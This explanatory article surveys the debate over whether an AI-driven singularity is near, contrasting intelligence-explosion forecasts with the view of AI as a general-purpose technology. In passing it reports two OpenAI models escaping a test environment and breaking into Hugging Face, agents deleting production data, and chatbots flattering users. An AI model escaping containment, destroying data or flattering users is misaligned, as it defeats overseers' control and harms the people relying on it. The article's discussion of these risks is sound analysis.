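# Is a technological singularity near? The expert disagreement and the case for AI as a general-purpose technology

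## What "singularity" and "general-purpose technology" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Most people who use the term today expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about by taking over the work of improving AI. Other researchers class AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, nearly every industry adopts and which changes the economy over decades. For most of its history the singularity was a subject for mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of large AI companies began to say it had arrived.

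Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now competes with it, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that he made the same claim as early as January. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more guarded, saying at the close of Google's developer conference on 19 May that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity".

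Whether these men are right depends on what they mean by "singularity", which they have said little about. Hassabis came closest to a definition when he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". On that reading, the claim is hard to dispute but uninformative. He later conceded, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that his wording was "a little bit provocative", and said he had chosen it to get governments and economists to prepare. Altman gave no definition on the podcast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the term, and Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected the claim outright in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

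### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

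Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably." He shows that a machine better than its designers at designing machines can produce a better successor, but not that each improvement will be as large as the last. If the first redesign adds 10% to the machine's ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines will keep improving forever, but the total gain will never exceed about 21%. An explosion requires each round to make the next at least as easy or as fruitful, and whether it does is an empirical question.

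Good's version also doesn't require a machine with purposes of its own, which the arguments of July 2026 often missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, interviewed the technology analyst Brian Jackson after the Hugging Face breach. Jackson said the singularity had not come, because the models were not setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. That may be a good reason to worry less about the breach, but a perfectly obedient system that designed its own successors, each faster than the last, would still fit Good's description.

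Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern name. His list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, records a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gave a fuller account. It adopted Good's idea of a runaway increase in intelligence but defined the singularity by its effect on human foresight, as the point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He thought that minds able to run such experiments far faster than humans do would make the future as different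 from the human past as humans are from other animals.

Vinge saw AI as only one route to superhuman intelligence. He also listed large computer networks that "wake up", computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological enhancement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended as of December 2026. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, and a forecast that always stays thirty years ahead can't be proved wrong.

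The word is older than Vinge's use of it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a 1950s conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

His definition has a weakness as a test, though, because predictability depends on who is predicting and what they want to know. Few people in 1900 could have described 1950, yet nobody calls that half-century a singularity. It may also be impossible to notice crossing into a singularity. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to drifting over the event horizon of a black hole.

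Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who brought the idea to a general audience, bases his forecasts on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The merger sets him apart from Good, who expected machines to leave people behind. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Kurzweil describing thinking machines as "a way of us expanding who we are", and he says this expansion will be exponential.

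Someone could therefore agree with Kurzweil about the trend but believe that Good's explosion will never happen, or expect the explosion to happen in a laboratory while most people have no implant or interface.

Economists use "singularity" more narrowly, to mean growth in output, or in output per person, whose yearly rate rises without limit. An economy that grows by 3% every year is not approaching a singularity in this sense, but one that grows by 3%, then 4%, then 6%, then 10% might be. An advantage of this definition is that national accounts could help show whether a singularity is approaching.

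### Why exponential growth is not a singularity

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", Axios reports. Taken literally, that is a more modest claim than Altman's.

Let x be any quantity that grows, such as the ability of AI software, and let t be time in years. In ordinary exponential growth, x increases at a rate proportional to its current size, as in dx/dt = 0.1x. If x starts at 1, the solution is x = e^(0.1t). The quantity grows 10% a year, compounded continuously, and its doubling time stays at about seven years.

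Now let the growth rate itself rise with x, as it might if better AI sped up AI research: dx/dt = 0.1x². Starting again from 1, the solution is the hyperbolic curve x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The quantity takes five years to double from 1 to 2 and two and a half years to double again, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly ten years.

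| Years elapsed | Exponential, dx/dt = 0.1x | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

At year ten the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the formula divides by zero. The exponential curve is finite at every date. Kurzweil has sometimes argued that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, but even that faster curve stays finite. His 2045 is therefore the date by which he expects machine ability to have reached a particular, very high level, not a mathematical singularity in his curve.

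The same reasoning applies to the family of curves given by dx/dt = ax^p, where a is positive. If p is greater than 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. If p equals 1, growth is exponential. If p is less than 1, x still grows, but its percentage growth rate falls over time. Good's argument establishes that x feeds back into its own growth, but it doesn't establish the value of p, and feedback with p below 1 gives no explosion. Outside this family, a growth rate that starts at 10% and gains one percentage point every year rises without limit, as the economists' definition requires, yet x is finite in every year.

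A literal singularity is impossible because no physical process reaches infinity. Limits on chips, electricity and the time that experiments take would stop the hyperbolic curve before year ten. The serious claim is about the shape of the curve before those limits take effect. If they take effect at x = 100, the hyperbolic curve reaches them in 9.9 years and the exponential in 46. Both then flatten, but the two histories still differ enormously. The objection that "nothing grows forever" doesn't refute this claim without some reason to think that the limits are close.

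The matter is hard to settle by looking at recent progress, because after two years the curves in the table differ by about 2%, less than the error in most measurements of AI ability. The sense that the present is a turning point doesn't help either. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, remarked in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve ahead looks impossibly steep and the curve behind looks flat. He is right mathematically, since an exponential curve that is shifted in time and rescaled is still the same curve, so no point on it is special. Doubling times that keep shrinking would be better evidence. A single drop in doubling time wouldn't be enough, because a burst of investment can move a technology from a slow exponential to a faster one without any feedback from AI.

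People also confuse speed with discontinuity. A discontinuity is a jump from one value to another without passing through those between. The hyperbolic curve has no jumps before year ten, but an observer who checked it only at year 9 and year 9.9 would see a tenfold rise in under eleven months and might well call it a jump. An intelligence explosion could likewise be continuous and still leave institutions that act once a year with almost no time to respond.

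AI researchers discuss this as "takeoff", the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and disagree about whether it would be slow or fast. Fortune (2025) placed Altman toward the slow end, based on his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Vinge was at the fast end, writing that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye". The idea of a gentle singularity is coherent but hard to refute because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, if the change begins while daily life looks normal, each new AI product can count as another sign of it.

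### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Three further terms recur in this dispute, and people often run them together with the singularity and with each other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Live Science asks for human-level thinking in any discipline, which is stricter than "most". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported in March that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia thought AGI had already been achieved. Two months later, Hassabis said he expected it around 2030, or possibly 2029. Both are well informed and looking at the same systems, so they probably have different thresholds in mind. Huang has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. This is consistent with his claim about AGI, because AGI is a level of ability,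 and a world could reach that level and then improve at an ordinary pace.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight. The distinction matters for forecasts because a fast copy of a human researcher still has to wait for slow experiments. A better kind of mind might need fewer experiments, though nobody knows how many fewer.

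Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of this process. In practice, self-improvement comes in degrees, although Shivam calls it a threshold that one can in principle check, because a system either is doing it or isn't. Hassabis uses "soft self-improvement" to mean that coding tools make his engineers more productive. In his 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with full autonomy.

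The complete form had not arrived by August 2026, when Axios reported that humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Altman himself expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028, as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, observed in comments relayed by Shivam. Altman's July 2026 claim that "we are in it" was at best premature if the singularity means Good's explosion, but he has a case if it means the period in which the first parts of the loop appear.

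### General-purpose technologies

The rival description, "general-purpose technology", comes from economic history. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the characteristics of such a technology in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), and the *Journal of Econometrics* published the final version in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who later used these characteristics to compare electricity with information technology, list three: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes other new things easier to invent and produce.

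Electricity has all three marks. Factories, homes, railways and telegraph offices came to depend on it, and engineers kept making it cheaper to generate and transmit. It also made possible inventions outside the power industry, including radio, the refrigerator and cheap aluminium smelting. But technologies can have these marks to different degrees, and economists disagree about particular cases. Jovanovic and Rousseau thought the electricity and information technology eras were broadly similar, while Robert Gordon, whom they cite as the pessimist, thought information technology fell short of electricity.

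This definition is compatible with an intelligence explosion. The third mark is that a general-purpose technology prompts invention in other fields, and the inventor need not be a person. Electric light let engineers work later into the evening, but people still designed the generators. If AI systems came to design better AI systems with little human help, AI would have all three marks and also fit Good's description.

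A milder version of the loop is not new. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Decades of better compilers did not produce an intelligence explosion, so the existence of feedback is not enough to infer one. But a compiler takes over only one step of a programmer's work and leaves people to decide what to build, so its history doesn't show that the feedback will stay as weak once AI does most of the research.

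Both descriptions can also be true at once in different places. Axios pointed out that even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside the laboratories, daily life might change far more slowly, because companies would have to redesign their work and employees would have to decide when to trust the systems. In that case, AI software could follow the hyperbolic curve for a time while hospitals and courts adopted it at about the pace that factories adopted the electric motor.

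## The case that an intelligence explosion is close

People who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years don't deny that hospitals and courts adopt new tools slowly. They expect AI to become so capable, so soon, that the usual pace of adoption will be a poor guide. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides their view into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI and so speed it up dramatically, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Williams doubts the speed but thinks sceptics have no knockdown argument. Splitting his first claim into its parts gives five premises:

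1. AI will soon do most of the work of AI research.
2. Companies can run many fast copies of such an AI, so total research effort will rise enormously.
3. Diminishing returns and scarce computing power will not cancel the gain.
4. The resulting systems will far exceed human ability.
5. Such ability will transform the world quickly.

### What each premise adds

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the claim about research work in *Import AI 455* (2026). He observes that many of researchers' tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, and that by May 2026 AI systems could complete some software tasks that take people about twelve hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites records of internal use at OpenAI and Google, where AI reliably completes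 only much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply.

Having AI do "most of the work" may also be too little for an explosion. Suppose the steps of a research project must be done in order, and AI instantly does those that used to take 90% of the time. If people take as long as before over the rest, the project goes ten times faster, and improving AI at its steps can't speed it up further. An explosion requires the human share to keep shrinking. Otherwise, AI is still a very good tool, but the speed of human researchers limits progress.

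Once an AI can do research well, a company can copy it to create a larger workforce than it could ever hire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he bases this on AI that works ten times as fast as people, around the clock. His figure is slightly high, since ten times human speed for all 168 hours of a week equals 42 forty-hour weeks, but the order of magnitude is right. However, 100,000 copies may not be as useful as 100,000 human researchers, because copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots and have many of the same ideas. Naam also argued in a separate post that swarms of AI agents achieve less than many people believe. If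 he is right, companies would get cheaper research but not vastly more of it.

More effort produces an explosion only if it grows faster than the problems get harder. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate, in work that Noahpinion summarises, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly argues that as scaling gets more expensive, so does every further task that AI companies want to solve. Experiments also need chips, which extra thinking doesn't supply. Those who expect an explosion generally accept that returns diminish, but they are betting that effort will grow faster than returns shrink, meaning that p is greater than 1 in the growth equation given earlier. If they are wrong, automation produces a burst of progress that fades, though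 a burst that packed ten years of progress into two would still be a very large event.

The next step in the argument is from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current systems are narrow, since a model that can solve a famous mathematical problem still can't edit his videos. But he expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he thinks the systems at the end of that year will be general in the way people are. The argument is weakest for skills that may require practice on problems found only in places like courtrooms or hospitals, where nobody can run ten thousand attempts overnight. AI might then advance quickly in computer science but much less elsewhere, which would delay a transformation of the whole economy.

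For the last premise, Williams cites a claim from Forethought, a research organisation, that AI may compress a century of technological progress into a decade. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defended this claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by comparing growth rates. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, the combined effort would grow at roughly AI's rate. Their argument is about the pace of invention, and adoption could take longer because people would still have to build factories and run clinical trials.

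Some of the feared changes wouldn't need broad adoption, however. A new weapon, for example, needs only one user. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, expects the AI systems that come out of the feedback loop to be able to develop novel weapons very quickly, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A near date depends on every step in this argument, but AI could become superhuman even if some steps fail. Noahpinion predicts that even steady progress, with no explosion, will make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. Refuting the claims about copies and diminishing returns would therefore show that superintelligence will come later, and perhaps more gradually, but not that it won't come.

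The chain also explains how people who largely agree can make very different forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation Patel hosted, Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. The first four premises must all hold for that to happen. Giving each premise a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, results in a forecast of 20%, and raising each to 84% results in 50%.

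### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument, *AI 2027*, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, with technical forecasts attached. The story runs through four milestones, each with a speed-up taken from the forecast of how fast AI would take off. A speed-up of 5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as its human researchers alone would make in five.

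| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of AI research at the level of the best human researcher, but faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
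| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task at a level far above the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The early speed-ups are small compared with the workforce behind them. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only about four times faster, slightly below the forecast's figure. By then the company is limited by the time and chips its experiments need, and by the need to decide which ones are worth running, rather than by coding.

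That judgement, which AI researchers call "research taste", separates automated coding from automated research. The same group's later definitions reflect this difference. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Such a company might still keep all its researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived roughly when a company would prefer its AI researchers with no humans to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also moved their forecast for this milestone earlier, to some point in 2027. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that most of the current discussion also treats taste as the main limit.

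OpenBrain crosses the gap in about five months. It has its automated coders build training exercises in which a thousand copies of the AI receive some chips and a research challenge. The copies score higher for more impressive results. This works only if the scoring separates impressive results from those that merely look impressive, which is also the main difficulty for Patel's argument below.

The forecasters estimated the later dates by guessing how long each step would take human researchers alone, then adjusting for the speed-up from AI. They guessed about 19 years, with a very wide range, for the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. At a constant 25-fold speed-up, that step would take nine months. But the forecast has the speed-up rising towards 250-fold, and if it rises smoothly the step takes between three and four months, close to the gap between August and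 November in the table. If the speed-up instead rose from 5-fold to 50-fold, the step would take about a year and a half. The rapid pace forecast for late 2027 therefore depends heavily on how much the first generation of automated researchers could achieve with the chips available to them, and nobody has yet observed such a generation.

### Software, chips and factories

Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes from better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a software-driven explosion from two that involve more of industry.

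In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while running on existing chips. Each round of improvement could be short, because a company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines at once. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, and each round has to wait for factories to produce them. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also take over chip production, which means building more factories and the equipment inside them. This would be the slowest to begin, but it could continue after software had run out of improvements, because the supply of chips would be growing.

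The premise about scarce computing power is therefore hardest to defend for a software explosion, in which research effort multiplies while the stock of chips for experiments stays roughly fixed. A full-stack explosion relaxes that limit, but a near date for it is hard to defend because chip factories take years to build. Anyone who predicts an explosion by 2028 is in practice predicting a software explosion. If AI companies turned out to be short of chips for experiments, that would be strong evidence against this prediction but much weaker evidence against an industrial explosion in the 2030s.

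### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Early in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI could match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics had changed his mind. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

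Patel attributes the leap to how AI systems are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works best when checking takes little effort and the model can make thousands of attempts. A computer can check a formal proof, and Patel argues that it can also check results in AI research, for instance by measuring how well a newly trained model predicts text it has never seen.

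He also thinks that persistence and wide reading help in both fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which dates from a 2017 paper. Many researchers had already identified its central idea, attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that had read everything and could keep trying combinations of ideas indefinitely might find many such missed chances. But the example is chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other combinations looked equally promising in 2015 and would have led nowhere.

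The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has begun to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research because AI companies mainly want methods that work, not the understanding that mathematicians want.

This is a good reply for much of AI engineering, but some useful methods needed new theory. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists several from a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. One is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal settings during training, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. People used theoretical insight to discover Muon and the other deep improvements on the list, as recently as January 2026.

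A more basic difference between AI research and mathematics is how much time and computing power it takes to check an idea. A large training run can occupy a data centre for months, so no AI could practise on thousands of them. Researchers can test ideas on small models first. The Muon optimizer did well in runs of about half an hour, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But not every improvement carries over to a larger model, and finding out which ones do requires a large run. An AI could practise on small experiments, but the analogy with mathematics holds only to the extent that their results predict what happens in large models.

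Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics on X, thinks he skipped the hardest part. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel answers with measures that don't depend on a particular method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, and their design also turned out to be good at generating images. A wide range of tests is harder to game than a single test, but they all score a finished system, perhaps months after somebody chose the research question that led to it, so they are a slow and noisy way to teach an AI which questions to choose.

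The new benchmark *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste, which is part of what is in dispute. It gave AI models eight unpublished research problems. Each model designed a series of experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. The score depended on how much computing the experiments used, so a model that reached an expert's result with half the computing counted as having twice the taste. Compared with the best human expert on each task, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing, a ratio of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

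If this result holds up, it also helps Patel answer the cost objection, because choosing better experiments gets more research out of scarce chips. The trend is less clear. Measured by computing saved, the models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of their final results. TasteVal also gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste.

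### What the laboratories claim and what they stand to gain

Executives at the AI companies make similar claims, with more reservations than their critics tend to notice. Early in 2026 Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that it could come much sooner. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that his main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify. He thought AI would still do the verifiable tasks even if it failed to generalise to the others. By September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he called for slower development.

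Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that superintelligence could be less than a decade away. OpenAI announced at the same time that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman said the company might "totally fail" to do so. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers said that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Such automation would largely establish the first premise but leave open the question of diminishing returns.

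Many of these people would profit if investors believed them. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Zvi records in *AI #195*. Shortly before that, it told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Dean Ball writes in the Hyperdimensional post *Iron Makes Iron*. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI, Axios reports, and Jeff Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which has a similar plan.

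An AI company gains from telling investors that its product will soon build its own successor, but it also gains from telling legislators that there is no emergency. Ball works at OpenAI, though he stresses that he speaks only for himself. In his post, he warns that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead to laws that penalise using AI to improve AI. Some advocates of the view that an intelligence explosion is close work outside the AI companies. Kokotajlo runs a non-profit and wants AI development to slow down, and Patel came to the view after doubting it, though both have reputations and audiences to think about.

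Commercial interest is a good reason to discount claims that rest on the speaker's word, but it has little bearing on arguments outsiders can examine, such as whether small experiments predict large ones or whether copies of a model duplicate each other's ideas. This distinction matters most for evidence from inside the companies. Mother Jones found that when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors.

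## The case that AI is a normal general-purpose technology

The last premise in the argument for an imminent intelligence explosion is that very capable AI would quickly transform the world outside the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, reject this premise and would do so even if AI research sped up enormously. They presented their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which they are now expanding into a book. They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades and with people in control throughout. This is their median forecast, and they attach no probabilities to it.

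The essay happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have treated the two as opposites ever since. A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) still presented whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

### What "normal" means

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it will have its effects in the way earlier technologies did, through people and institutions deciding how to use it. They reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that shapes its own future. Many people assume the word means that AI is unimportant, but Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal. The host of an Internet Archive book talk with Kapoor in January 2026 introduced their idea of AI as "plain old, boring, normal technology".

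Normal technologies can also be very hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that AI companions and "AI psychosis", which they link to chatbots flattering users, took most observers by surprise. The AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted didn't materialise. They also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like", which was very accurate about the technology but, as Kokotajlo has conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. If that pattern holds, the forecasts of AI ability in *AI 2027* deserve more trust than its story about what governments and companies do next.

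Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. A reader can accept one of these without the others, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors do accept most of the description.

### Four stages and what slows each one

The framework adapts an older theory of how innovations spread, which separates inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the last step in two, because individuals can start using a tool long before institutions reorganise around it. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software in his slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

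| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time spent learning, concern about safety |
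| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limit in the first row. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that new ideas replace old ones any faster. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have now spent most of a decade on the transformer. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. This is good evidence that AI researchers crowd around the same ideas, but weak evidence that AI will improve slowly, because the leap in mathematics that changed Patel's mind happened while the transformer was dominant.

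The gap between models and products is better documented. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, scores 70% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. It may succeed every time on the same 70, so a firm can delegate those to it. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any of the 100, so someone has to check its work on all of them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) reported that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

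His team therefore measured consistency separately, along with whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it detects its own failures, and whether those failures are recoverable. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. How much that gain matters depends on the starting level, since going from 90% to 95% halves the failures. Still, the slow improvement helps explain why companies that rushed to automate whole processes have run into trouble, including agents deleting production data.

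Early adoption takes time because people have to find out what a tool is good for. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, when OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, began switching to thinking automatically. Users hadn't learned anything new, so some of what looks like slow human learning is bad product design, which a company can fix quickly with an update.

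Adapting to AI can mean rewriting labour laws or redesigning hospitals, which a software update cannot do. It often requires many people to change together, and it can stall for a long time even when everyone can see the benefit. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite its obvious drawbacks. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to be similarly slow. As of July 2026, he thought it had barely begun even in software engineering, where workers had adopted AI unusually fast.

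### A sepsis alarm and a self-driving car

One of the essay's examples is a tool built by the medical-records company Epic to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. After enough false alarms, staff might well ignore its correct warnings too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes this example at length to attack it.

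Here the prediction method and the product both existed, but good results on the company's own data didn't carry over to the places where doctors needed them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of such failures explains a wider pattern. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers. They conclude that where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption lags decades behind invention, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration will keep adoption slow.

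The sepsis tool doesn't fit this conclusion well, though, because hospitals were already using it when it overwhelmed doctors with alerts. Caution didn't keep a flawed product out of use, and a better one might have spread just as easily.

The development of self-driving cars shows how safety concerns can slow AI progress. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the car drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data, which improves the software. But a crash is far more harmful than a lost game, so developers could make the conditions only a little more realistic in each round, and the process took more than two decades.

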